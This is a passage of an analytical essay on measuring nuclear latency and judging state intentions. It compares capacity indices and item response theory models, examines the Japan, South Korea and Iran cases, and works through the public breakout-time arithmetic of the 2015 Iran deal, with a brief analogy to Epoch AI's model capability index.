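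Jo and Gartzke also acknowledged that scoring each requirement as yes or no was a weakness, but they saw no clear way to say how much of a resource was enough. They published two versions of the index, one in which a country keeps its point after it stops making a product and one in which it loses the point. If weapons skills depend on practice, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, the second version is more realistic, though a steelworker's skills and a bomb designer's may fade at different speeds.

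### A record of plants

Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach measured capacity more directly, by listing the enrichment and reprocessing plants that can produce fissile material. *Almost Nuclear*, Martinec's presentation on this research, gives their original totals of 241 plants and 31 countries. *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann 2016) lists 253 plants built between 1939 and 2012. It records each plant's dates of construction and operation, its process, and whether it had a military purpose, received foreign help or began in secret.

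Ten of the 31 countries went on to build nuclear weapons. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) uses a similar definition and counts 32 countries that have had the capacity at some time. Both totals are lower than Stoll's count of 48 for a single year, even though they cover the whole nuclear age.

Fuhrmann and Tkach searched for plants only in the 69 countries that had built a research reactor. They wanted at least two independent sources before listing a plant, and at least five before concluding that a country had never pursued one. Even with these sensible rules, the record leaves out any plant that nobody has reported. Of the 31 countries, 21 built at least one plant in secret, so the record depends on outsiders eventually finding out. It is probably least complete for the years just before 2012.

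The plants also vary widely in capacity. About 40 percent were laboratory facilities, some of which could produce only tiny amounts of plutonium. In its simplest form, the measure counts any country with one working plant as latent, which puts Romania in the same group as Japan. Researchers can set a stricter rule, such as excluding laboratories, but then they must decide how large a plant must be to count. A cutoff at commercial scale would leave out Israel and North Korea, which both made enough material for bombs in smaller plants.

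### Three countries in 2001

Sagan points out that Jo and Gartzke's index placed Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Readers can work out both countries' scores from the requirements he says each lacked.

| Country | Score out of seven | Enrichment or reprocessing plants | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinidad and Tobago | 5 | None known | None |
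| South Africa | 5 | Had built and used them | Built six, then dismantled them |
| North Korea | 4 | Had reprocessed spent fuel | First test in 2006 |

Trinidad and Tobago lost points only for having no uranium and no reactor experience, the two requirements most specific to nuclear work. North Korea lost three points because it was scored as lacking chemical engineers, nitric acid, and explosives and electronics specialists. It was a major exporter of long-range missiles at the time, so it almost certainly had people who understood explosives and electronics.

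Two of North Korea's three missing points concern its chemical industry, and South Africa lost the same two. A single gap in a country's industry can therefore lower its score by two points. Jo and Gartzke took the chemical data from the UN's statistical yearbooks, so a secretive government might also lose points by not publishing figures.

The record of plants puts the three countries in a much more believable order, but it leaves out stockpiles. In 2002 South Africa still had 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection, which a count of working plants could miss. Neither measure covers warhead design or the armed forces' ability to use a weapon, and the industrial index covers missiles only to the extent that a country with a car industry can build them.

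### Item response theory

Some indicators are better evidence than others, so weighting them differently is an obvious improvement. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, objected that earlier measures treated every indicator as equally informative and ignored measurement error. They estimated the weights from the data with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing.

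A teacher who wants to know how good students are at mathematics can't observe their ability directly, only which questions they get right. Questions differ in two ways. Some are harder than others, and some are better at separating strong students from weak ones. A badly worded question may be hard for everyone and reveal very little. In the nuclear case, countries take the place of students and indicators take the place of questions. The standard formula, which *Variable Selection in Latent Regression IRT Models via Knockoffs* (2022) credits to a 1968 work by Birnbaum, has two parameters for each indicator:

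P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a country has the indicator, and θ is the country's unobserved proficiency. The difficulty, b, is the proficiency at which the probability reaches one half. The informativeness, a, which specialists usually call discrimination, sets how steeply the probability rises around that point.

Suppose an enrichment plant has a difficulty of 1 and an informativeness of 2. A country with a proficiency of 0 then has a 12 percent chance of having such a plant, and a country with a proficiency of 2 has an 88 percent chance. If a nuclear power plant has the same difficulty but an informativeness of 0.5, the chances are 38 and 62 percent. Learning that a country has a power plant therefore changes an estimate of its proficiency much less than learning that it has an enrichment plant.

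Now take two imaginary countries, each with two of three indicators. The parameters are invented.

| Indicator | Difficulty | Informativeness | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power plant | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Enrichment plant | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |

On a simple count, A and B tie. To estimate their proficiency, a statistician multiplies the probabilities of everything each country has and lacks, and looks for the values of θ that make the result most likely. In the logarithm of that product, only one term depends on both θ and the country's own record:

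θ × (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃)

Here x is 1 if the country has the indicator and 0 if it doesn't. The sum in brackets is a weighted count, which comes to 1.5 for A and 3 for B. If proficiency follows a standard bell curve across all countries, the best estimate is about 0.13 for A and 0.94 for B. The 90 percent ranges are wide, from −1.2 to 1.3 for A and from −0.3 to 2.1 for B, and there is roughly a one in five chance that A is more proficient than B.

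The weighted count does not include difficulty. When every country is scored on the same indicators, a country gets no extra credit for building something hard unless that indicator is also more informative. A simpler version of the theory, the one-parameter or Rasch model, treats all indicators as equally informative, so A and B would tie again. Smith and Spaniel's objection to equal weights therefore requires at least the two-parameter version. This also fits Martinec's description of their model, in which an activity can be a noisy indicator however difficult it is.

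### What ν-CLEAR's weights can show

Martinec reports that Smith and Spaniel found exploring nuclear weapons, running power plants and reprocessing to be relatively noisy indicators. The result for reprocessing is surprising, because Fuhrmann and Tkach count any country with a reprocessing plant as latent.

One possible explanation is how the model weights its indicators. It treats an indicator as informative if countries that have it also tend to have the other indicators, and it does not use data on how quickly countries built bombs. If most of the list reflects general industrial and scientific development, a plant in a poor country such as North Korea will look like noise, although it may be the most important fact about that country. The quality of the estimates therefore depends on the list of indicators. Including weapons exploration also mixes some evidence of intention into a measure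 meant to capture capacity.

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2020), which applies the same theory to software, sets out the theory's usual assumptions. One is that a single trait underlies all the answers. This seems doubtful for nuclear weapons, since a state can develop Levite and Dalton's five attributes at different rates. Another is that indicators are independent once proficiency is known. Nuclear activities often depend on each other, and Martinec lists this as a shortcoming of ν-CLEAR. For example, a reprocessing plant is of little use without a reactor to supply it. A model that treats related activities as separate evidence tends to give error ranges that are too narrow.

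Publishing an error range is still an improvement. Jo and Gartzke's index does not indicate that a one-point difference may be meaningless. Smith and Spaniel show how researchers can carry the uncertainty into later work, such as studies of whether latency deters attack.

### Why a ranking gives no date

None of these scores measures how far a country is from a bomb. In item response theory, adding 10 to every country's proficiency (θ) and every indicator's difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no particular value of θ can mark the threshold. In 2001, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the maximum score of seven on Jo and Gartzke's index, though none of them could make fissile material.

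Sagan thinks these lists measure self-sufficiency, a country's ability to build a weapon without outside help. He uses "latency" to mean how quickly it could build one. Stoll argued that it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to deny the bomb to a country that had everything on his list. But Sagan notes that every nuclear power so far has had some foreign help, so none has needed to be fully self-sufficient.

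People nevertheless treat such counts as estimates of how soon countries could build nuclear weapons. In 2004 ElBaradei of the IAEA said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make them, and discussed what would follow if those countries also had the fissile material. A year later, Greenpeace cited him as admitting that 35 to 40 countries could build them "in several months".

Predicting when a country could build a bomb requires estimating how much work remains. Wohlstetter and his colleagues sorted countries this way in *Swords from Plowshares* in 1977. They put nine countries with access to fissile material, including Japan and Sweden, within a year of a first bomb. They estimated that another 15, which had a reactor but no separated material, would need about four years, and the rest at least six. These estimates are more useful than a score, but they were based on American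 experience, and the four-year group included Israel, which by most accounts already had usable weapons.

A 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used the records of many countries to find that centrifuge enrichment had taken an average of 14 years to produce significant quantities of enriched uranium, and that only seven of the 18 countries interested in it had succeeded. Sagan doubts that such averages apply to new programs, because export controls have tightened and smuggling networks have appeared since the early cases. *Nuclear Weapons Latency* defines latency as the expected time to a deliverable weapon, taking a state's motivations into account, so estimating it requires a judgment about the state's intentions.

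Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is probably "a chimera", since countries that start from the same technical level will take different lengths of time to build a weapon. He is right about judging a single country, but scores are more defensible in studies of many countries, where random errors partly cancel out. The industrial index, however, systematically underrates poor and secretive countries that put their resources into weapons, and those are often the cases that matter most.

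### Epoch AI's index of model capabilities

Epoch AI, a research group, uses a related method to compare AI models. Its *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index as a single scale built from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch uses the two-parameter formula to predict a model's score on each benchmark and reports each model's capability with a 90 percent range. The scale is as arbitrary as the nuclear one, so Epoch fixes it by placing two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150. The index can show that one model is more capable overall than another, even if they took different tests. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), shows how to use the same method to detect a sudden acceleration in progress. This information could help an evaluator decide which models to examine first.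 But Epoch calls a value on the index "an abstract number", and no value marks the point at which a model could help someone attack a power grid. A model with a middling score might be unusually good at one dangerous task, much as North Korea could make plutonium while scoring four out of seven. Separate scores for different skills reduce this problem. Epoch publishes them for software engineering and mathematics, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* divides the general score into four. These scores help with a specific danger only if some of the benchmarks test for it. Even then, they reflect what the model did under test conditions, which may be less than someone else could get it to do.

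## Telling capacity from intention

Governments react to what they think a state will do with its nuclear capacity. Israel and the United States bombed Iran, which had enriched enough uranium for about ten bombs, but no government has attacked Japan's nuclear plants, although Japan has separated enough plutonium for thousands. No measure of capacity explains this difference, whether it counts kilograms of material, weeks needed to build a bomb, or points on an index.

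Governments also react to how much harm they expect a bomb to do. A government that thought Japan and Iran equally likely to build one would still worry more about Iran if it expected an Iranian bomb to do more harm. Japan is an American ally, whereas Iran has fought both Israel and the United States. Debates about intention often mix this judgment about harm with the separate judgment of how likely the state is to choose to build a bomb.

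Alvin Chew argues in RSIS that the IAEA should assess intent alongside breakout time, using intelligence and knowledge of a country's politics and region. He suggests it develop measures of intent with organizations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington. The proposal addresses a gap, but the agency's authority rests largely on counting material, and governments would find it much easier to dismiss a finding about their intent as political than a count of their material.

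Judging a state's intentions matters more as it gets closer to a bomb. Levite and Dalton think US assessments under President Biden showed this, because once Iran had reached the threshold, the seriousness of the threat depended mainly on how analysts read its leaders. But these judgments also go out of date faster near the threshold. Leaders who are ten years from a weapon can change their minds without causing an emergency, but if they are three months away, an accurate report of what they want today gives very little warning.

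### Signs that a state wants the option

Bowen and Moran's phrase "latency with intent" defines hedging by its purpose, so an analyst still needs a way to recognize that purpose. The political scientist Vipin Narang has a checklist for "hard hedgers", states that try to reach the threshold with much of a working weapons program already in place. As *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* summarizes it, a hard hedger can produce weapons-grade material, has done theoretical work on nuclear weapons, is working on ways to deliver them, and has a mainstream debate about whether to seek the bomb. Brewer thinks Iran met all four criteria from 2023 to 2025.

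Two of the four criteria are weak evidence of intention on their own, because Japan can also make fissile material and many countries build missiles for conventional war. Theoretical work on weapons is stronger evidence, because a civilian program does not need it, and a mainstream debate at least shows that people with influence take the idea seriously. A state that meets all four criteria still has to decide to build a weapon.

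Analysts use several other signs, and each has a known weakness.

| Sign | Why it suggests a weapons purpose | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium above 20 percent, or turning it into metal | Few peaceful uses | It is legal, and a state may want a bargaining chip |
| Stockpiling far more material than reactors need | The surplus could supply weapons | Japan has a huge stock of plutonium |
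| Building plants in secret | Most countries that did so probably wanted a bomb | A state may be hiding the plants from attack |
| Preparing a nuclear test site | The state may soon have a device to test | Brazil dug test shafts and never built a weapon |
| Research relevant to warheads | Reactors do not need it | Some of it also serves conventional weapons |
| Leaders' statements | They may reveal a plan | Leaders bluff, bargain and play to voters |

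Levite and Dalton cite earlier work by Carnegie's Nuclear Firewall Project, which concluded that no single sign is reliable or sufficient. Analysts have to look at how a whole program develops, including its pace, secrecy and safety standards. This is sensible advice, though it leaves a lot to judgment.

A state may also move toward a nuclear weapon mainly to win concessions for stopping. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained American help with civilian nuclear energy, along with a tacit promise of protection. Italy drew Washington's attention to a joint weapons project with France and Germany, and was eventually rewarded with a part in NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements. An analyst in 1957 could have interpreted every sign correctly without knowing whether either government wanted a bomb or concessions from the United States.

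Nor is there always a settled intention to discover. Levite and Dalton point out that leaders may disagree with one another, change their minds as a program advances, or put off the decision. A threshold program suits a divided government because hawks can regard it as progress and doves as restraint. (With an AI model, the intentions that matter belong to the people who use it, and there may be millions of them.)

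Openness seems to affect how other governments respond. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) used data on diplomatic events and found that the United States tended to cooperate more with states that had openly acknowledged, laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing plants. A small, visible plant may reassure the United States, or it may worry it just enough to make it offer something in return. A correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

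### Japan and South Korea

Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon range from less than six months to about two years. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann (2024) cites a 1999 US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that Japan could have at least a crude device within a year. He notes that some analysts estimate two years and others less than six months. Levite and Dalton (2026) estimate a matter of months.

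The estimates probably vary partly because they use different endpoints. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of one year was for a crude device. Levite and Dalton base their estimate on Japan's existing technical capabilities. Neither estimate includes the time Japan would need to decide to build a weapon, which could be long. Hymans and Gratias see many political obstacles to a quick decision. An analyst could reach an estimate of several years by adding that delay, or by counting the time to a reliable missile warhead instead of a first device.

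Estimates of how quickly Japan could build a nuclear weapon have hardly changed in half a century. In 1977, Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated that it could do so within a year, and it still has none. A country can therefore be capable of building a weapon quickly and still refrain for decades. A forecaster who predicted from capacity alone that Japan would build one would have been wrong every year since.

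The evidence about Japan's intentions is reassuring but not conclusive. Japan accepts IAEA inspections, and there is little public sign of active plans for a weapon. But Levite and Dalton report that Tokyo is reviewing its three non-nuclear principles, the long-standing policy of not possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country. Fuhrmann and Tkach also thought Japan might have developed its enrichment and reprocessing plants partly to keep the option of a bomb. If so, Japan has been hedging for decades, and other governments have accepted the hedging.

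South Korea discusses nuclear weapons far more openly but has less capacity to make them. It is not on RSIS's list of non-nuclear states that enrich uranium. By July 2026, according to Levite and Dalton, many South Korean politicians and some former officials were calling for "nuclear latency", meaning a weapons capability. Levite and Dalton link this to a wider fear among American allies that the United States will withdraw its protection. They also mention Poland, whose president wants a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", and Finland, whose parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law in June 2026.

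Such talk may be aimed at Washington as much as at North Korea. War on the Rocks describes a common pattern in which allies raise the possibility of getting the bomb, hoping the United States will strengthen its commitment to defend them. Brewer notes that several scholars, himself included, think South Korea has struggled to gain much leverage this way.

| | Japan | South Korea | Iran in early 2025 |
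|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Has separated plutonium for thousands of bombs | No enrichment industry | 275 kg of uranium at 60 percent |
| Public discussion | Reviewing its non-nuclear principles | Many politicians want the capability | Officials had threatened to change nuclear doctrine |
| Relations with the United States | Ally | Ally | Adversary |

The last row of the table best predicts how governments react. If they judged intention by public statements alone, South Korea would worry them more than Japan.

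### What Iran threatened and what it withheld

Iran made the most determined recent attempt to use a threshold capability for protection. Brewer traces this attempt from the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 to January 2025, using public statements, press reports and his conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. Iran's leaders wanted above all to keep the war away from Iran, but also to avoid diplomatic pressure and limit retaliation for attacks by the militias they supported.

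At first this worked fairly well. Iran sped up its production of uranium enriched to 60 percent in November 2023, just after the IAEA's board met without censuring it. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. The United States discouraged a censure in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its program. It was also slow to retaliate against the militias, which attacked US forces more than 170 times before Iran reined them in in February 2024. But Washington was trying to prevent a regional war in any case, so the nuclear program was at most one reason for its restraint.

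The threats became explicit in April, after Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the officer in charge of defending Iran's nuclear sites warned that attacking or even threatening them could make Iran reconsider its nuclear doctrine. In May Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said much the same about a threat to Iran's existence. According to Brewer, Iranian officials had never before threatened to build nuclear weapons if an enemy crossed a particular line. By May Israel had responded by destroying air-defense equipment that protected a nuclear site, but it did not attack the site itself, and Tehran may have concluded that the threats had worked.

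Over the next six months Iran's position became much worse, and it made fewer threats. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and destroyed about two thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. On October 26 Israel hit Iran's missile factories and destroyed its best air defenses. Iranian leaders had more reason to fear for their nuclear sites in the weeks before that attack than in April. Yet only 39 of the 290 members of parliament and one anonymous source came close to repeating the spring's threats. The head of the nuclear program instead stressed how many steps Iran would need to take to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brewer infers that Tehran now expected threats to provoke an attack. A more moderate president had also taken office that summer, which probably explains some of the change.

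Iran also held back. It did not start producing weapons-grade uranium, leave the treaty or order a bomb, even after Israel had crossed most of the lines Iranian officials had drawn. But it secretly expanded its research, and from about March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence detected computer modeling and other work that could help it build a weapon. By July, US agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Iran's enemies could therefore see that it was moving closer to a weapon in private while offering diplomacy in public, which badly undermined its reassurances.

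Brewer concludes that Iran's threshold status helped bring about the attack of June 2025. The nuclear program had advanced far enough to alarm Israel but was vulnerable, which made a strike tempting. Israel apparently doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, and it trusted its intelligence to detect a rush to build a bomb in time to stop it. The Biden administration had urged Israel not to hit the nuclear sites in 2024, but the Trump administration let the 2025 attack go ahead.

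His case that the program attracted the attack is strong, since the program was the main target and the secret research was one of Israel's reasons for acting. It is harder to say how much the program's growth added to the danger, because between 2023 and 2025 Iran also lost most of its other defenses, Israel became more willing to take risks after the Hamas attack, and a new American president took office. Any of these changes might have led to an attack even if the program had not advanced since 2023.

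The attack also shows that reading a state's intentions correctly may not prevent a strike. Israel attacked even though US and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not approved a bomb. Brewer suggests that, with Iran's capacity so high, whether he had decided to build one may no longer have mattered much to policymakers.

### Does latency protect a state?

In 2004 ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that a smart government would develop the capability to build a nuclear weapon but not the weapon itself, and called this "the best deterrence," according to War on the Rocks. Researchers have tested this idea statistically and reached conflicting conclusions.

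Fuhrmann and Tkach looked at pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000 and asked whether one had started a militarized dispute with the other. They used the simplest form of their measure, which counts a non-nuclear country as latent if it has at least one working plant. With other factors held at their averages, a latent country was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute. This is a large relative reduction in a small risk, since a given pair of countries rarely has a dispute in any one year. An active weapons program gave the target no additional protection.

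They also found that latent countries were 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but this result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for active weapons programs. They called their findings far from definitive and did not claim to have shown that latency caused the difference. Many latent countries are rich and have powerful allies, which could also discourage attacks in ways the model does not fully capture.

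Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), used a different design and reached a much gloomier conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found that latency gave no significant protection against violent disputes. Latent states were also more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. The two studies may be compatible. Militarized disputes include threats and displays of force as well as attacks, so latency could discourage minor challenges without preventing serious violence.

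After the 2015 nuclear deal, Mehta and Whitlark also predicted that latency would do more harm than good to Iran's economy and security. Sanctions and two bombing campaigns have borne this out, although the United States left the deal in 2018, so the prediction was never tested under the conditions they had in mind.

Fuhrmann tries to get closer to cause and effect in his later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024). Its chapter *Reaping Rewards* examines what changes when a country first becomes latent, including how often it has fatal disputes and international crises. The book concludes that latency strengthens deterrence and brings influence but also triggers conflict and arms races. According to NSI's 2025 summary of a talk he gave, also titled *Influence Without Arms*, the benefits tend to go to states with restrained programs, while those actively seeking weapons risk preventive strikes.

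He describes three ways in which a state without a bomb might deter an attack. It can threaten to build one, threaten to build one and use it later in the war, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. His examples show mixed results. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said in 1961 that his country would get atomic weapons "at any costs" if Israel did, but Israel built them anyway and Egypt never did. In 1991 the American commander in the Gulf War worried that Iraq might have a crude device, but his coalition still launched its ground attack. Yugoslavia made a similar threat in 1977 and nobody invaded it, but there is no way to know whether the threat was the reason.

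Tristan Volpe uses historical cases instead of statistics to study a related question, whether latency helps a state extract concessions. As Brewer summarizes his argument, a state must convince others both that it will build a bomb if they refuse its demands and that it won't if they agree. A state with little capacity has trouble making the threat believable, while one with a great deal has trouble convincing others that it will hold back. A state is therefore in the best position when it can produce fissile material but has not gone much further.

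Iran's case supports half of Volpe's argument. As its program grew, its promises of restraint became less believable, and the United States demanded limits that Tehran could not accept politically. But the argument also suggests that an advanced program should make a threat to build a bomb easy to believe, and Israel apparently did not believe Iran's. Iran clearly had the means to build a bomb, but it was much less clear that it would try while Israeli aircraft could reach its plants.

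Iran is a difficult test of Fuhrmann's theory because the result depends on how one condition is worded. Fuhrmann thinks latent deterrence works best when a state can make fissile material, has a lot at stake and does not appear set on building a bomb. Brewer takes the last condition to mean that the program must not be unambiguously for weapons. On that reading, he thinks Iran broadly met all three conditions, so by the theory it should have deterred the attack. But Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, says that a state must be able to reassure others that it is not bent on arming, and Iran plainly failed to reassure Israel.

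The stricter wording saves the theory, but the condition cannot predict much if analysts can tell only afterward whether a state was reassuring enough. The condition is also hard to meet while making threats, since every Iranian warning about changing doctrine made Iran's reassurances less convincing. Fuhrmann still thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed to benefit. They are certainly reassuring, but they also have American protection, so it would be hard to tell which had kept them safe.

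Iran shows that latency can fail when a state's enemies are stronger, well informed and able to reach its plants. One case cannot overturn an average taken across decades and dozens of countries. But most of the latent states in that average have never faced such enemies, so the average is a poor guide for states that do.

### When the label changes the behavior

Assessments of a state's nuclear status can also affect what the state does next. Hymans points out that social scientists, unlike physicists, study people who may react to how others measure and describe them. He therefore fears that a low threshold for counting a state as a nuclear power could make governments more willing to take the last step, rather than deter them from making fissile material as its supporters expect, because a government that others already treat as a nuclear power has less to lose by becoming one.

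Japan's history offers little support for either side. For years it fitted ElBaradei's description of a "virtual" nuclear weapon state, and one American analyst wrote that some people saw it as an "associate member of the nuclear club". Japan kept its plutonium despite the label, but it didn't build a bomb.

North Korea fits Hymans's worry better. American intelligence agencies had said since the 1990s that the country probably had a weapon or two. In 2005 James Kelly, who had recently left a senior post at the State Department, said a test "would just tell us what we already know". North Korea tested a device the next year. If Washington had already counted it as armed, a test would have done less harm to its standing there. But North Korea had its own reasons for wanting a bomb, and the test still led to UN Security Council sanctions.

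Being labeled a threshold state seems to have been partly a reward for Iran. Eslami presented this status as an achievement that made a bomb unnecessary. After visiting Iran in May 2024, Rafael Grossi of the IAEA said that officials there seemed pleased that others were taking them seriously as a nuclear and missile power. Iran kept adding centrifuges and highly enriched uranium through 2024, even though outsiders already regarded it as a threshold state, which is evidence against the hope that the label deters. But Iran did not take the last step to a bomb, so its case isn't good evidence that the label makes that step easier. For a while, recognition may even have been a substitute for the bomb, but it became much less attractive after the attacks showed how little protection it gave.

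In South Korea, the label "latency" may be making it easier to seek the ability to build nuclear weapons, a step that comes before building them. The word sounds technical and lawful, and politicians can campaign for latency without asking voters to support breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They might well want the same capability under another name, so this only suggests that the label has an effect.

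On balance, the four cases provide almost no evidence that the label "nuclear-capable" deters states by itself, and weak evidence that it encourages them. Its effect probably depends on what other governments do when they apply it. A state that gains prestige from the label has a reason to seek it, while one that expects sanctions or an attack has a reason to avoid it or to hide the work that would earn it.

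## Setting a limit by the warning time it leaves

A government's intentions are hard to read, and they can change faster than other governments can react. Negotiators and inspectors have therefore often tried to limit what a state could do quickly, whatever it wants. The usual guide to where such a limit belongs is timely warning, which means detecting a move toward a weapon early enough to respond before it succeeds. In the form of an inequality:

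breakout time > detection time + response time + margin for error

Detection time runs from the start of a violation until outsiders are sure enough of it to act. Response time is how long their response takes to work, which may be days for an air strike and years for sanctions. The margin covers mistakes in the other three figures. Suppose a state would need 12 months to break out, inspectors would need two months to confirm it, and other governments would need six to stop it. The limit then leaves a margin of four months. If the state's stockpile grows until breakout takes six months, the limit has failed, even if the state does not want a weapon.

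### How often inspectors have to look

The IAEA plans its inspections around a related figure, conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's safeguards glossary give the same conversion times. The 2001 edition also gives goals for how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity of nuclear material.

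| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Every goal in the table is at least as long as the longest conversion time beside it. A state that removed material just after an inspection could therefore have finished parts before the next inspection, and the inequality would fail even if other governments could respond instantly. An accounting check may also miss the diversion, since the 2001 glossary sets the chance of detection at 90 percent for high-priority checks and 20 percent for low-priority ones.

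The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has the facilities it needs, has practiced with dummy parts, and has built and tested the rest of the device. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, checked the shortest time, seven to ten days, against history. He found it reasonable because he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. It puzzled him that the detection goal for the same material was a month. He also thought that both periods were far too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff could not write a report and get it to the UN Security Council in that time. Tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

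Late detection can still deter a leader who expects exposure within weeks. But for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, inspections at these intervals cannot give timely warning. A limit has to stop a state from accumulating such material, as Wohlstetter and his colleagues argued in the 1970s. For less enriched uranium, inspecting every month instead of every year would give other governments between two and 11 months to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this approach, keeping Iran's uranium at a low enrichment level and monitoring it closely.

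### How the Iran deal added up to a year

In an interview with NPR (2015), President Obama said that Iran's breakout time was then about two to three months, and that the deal would raise it to at least a year. He argued that the deal was worth having whether or not Iran's government changed its ways. A limit based on capacity is attractive mainly because it is useful even without such a change.

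According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the deal let Iran keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed and use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium for ten years. It capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gas at 300 kilograms for 15 years. The Congressional Research Service gives the enrichment limit as 3.67 percent. The deal also restricted plutonium, for which Brookings (2015) put the breakout time at far more than a year.

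The formulas for separative work show why the deal needed both uranium limits. Three hundred kilograms of the gas contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which about 7.4 kilograms are uranium-235. That is less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to produce the rest by enriching natural uranium. Only the second row of the table describes the deal. The table assumes tails of 0.3 percent and an output of 1 SWU a year per centrifuge, the most an IR-1 can produce.

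| Stock of gas at 3.67 percent | Centrifuges | Time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,060 | 12.7 months |
| 300 kg | 5,060 | 10.5 months |
| 1,100 kg | 5,060 | 4.5 months |
| 1,100 kg | 1,900 | 12 months |

The second row falls short of a year because it assumes every machine performs at its maximum. At 0.85 SWU each, the time rises to just over 12 months. The calculation also leaves out set-up time and any machines Iran might have brought back from storage. The last two rows show that if Iran had kept enough low-enriched uranium for a whole weapon, it would have had to give up more than 3,000 additional centrifuges to stay a year away.

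Negotiators bargained this way over Iran's nuclear program. In Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (2015), an American official explained that a concession on one limit had to be offset by another to preserve the breakout time. The six governments negotiating with Iran each ran their own model without sharing it, and the official said their results were remarkably similar. The similar results are good evidence that the governments had the arithmetic right, but they are no evidence about secret plants, which the one-year estimate left out.

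### Why a year?

The Wisconsin Project traced the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his job as Obama's coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. Samore said a year's notice would be more than enough time to destroy the facility Iran was using. By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was describing a year as the minimum that would give the United States an opportunity to respond, but he did not explicitly mention force.

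At a briefing in March 2015, a reporter asked why the goal was a year and not nine or 15 months. According to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), a senior American official first said the decision was so old that they would have to go back and check, then said it came from complicated calculations using a classified model. But a model of enrichment can only estimate how long a breakout would take. The choice of a year also depends on how long a response would take, which is mostly a political judgment.

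Critics focused on that judgment. The Wisconsin Project cited Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist, who argued that once Iran's leaders had openly decided to break the deal, no new sanctions could change their minds within a year. A *PJ Media* column hostile to the deal pointed out that the major powers would first have to agree that Iran was cheating and then agree on what to do. North Korea had been under UN sanctions for almost nine years and was still building weapons. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* added that American officials would need time to verify any sign of a violation before acting on it.

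These objections are convincing about sanctions but much weaker about military force. Obama's example of a breakout was Iran expelling the inspectors and breaking their seals, which would need little validation. Military action can also follow quickly when a government has prepared for it. In June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran one day after the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards obligations, though Israel must have planned the attack long before. A year was therefore probably enough warning of an open dash if the United States was willing to bomb, but probably not otherwise.

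### Secret sites, expiry dates and knowledge

A secret plant would have made the detection time much harder to estimate. Baker (2023) reviewed past inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found that a system designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though in every case the state abandoned its weapons program or outsiders discovered it before it produced a weapon. The stronger system that replaced it gives inspectors wider access and has no known major failures, which is encouraging, although undiscovered failures would not appear in that record.

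The deal gave inspectors this wider access and let them monitor centrifuge workshops. An inspector who counts the machines as they are built has some chance of noticing if enough for a secret plant go missing. War on the Rocks argued during the negotiations that people should judge the constraints as a whole, by whether they would let other governments detect and stop an attempt, rather than by breakout time alone. This fairly describes the inequality, because better monitoring can compensate for a shorter breakout time.

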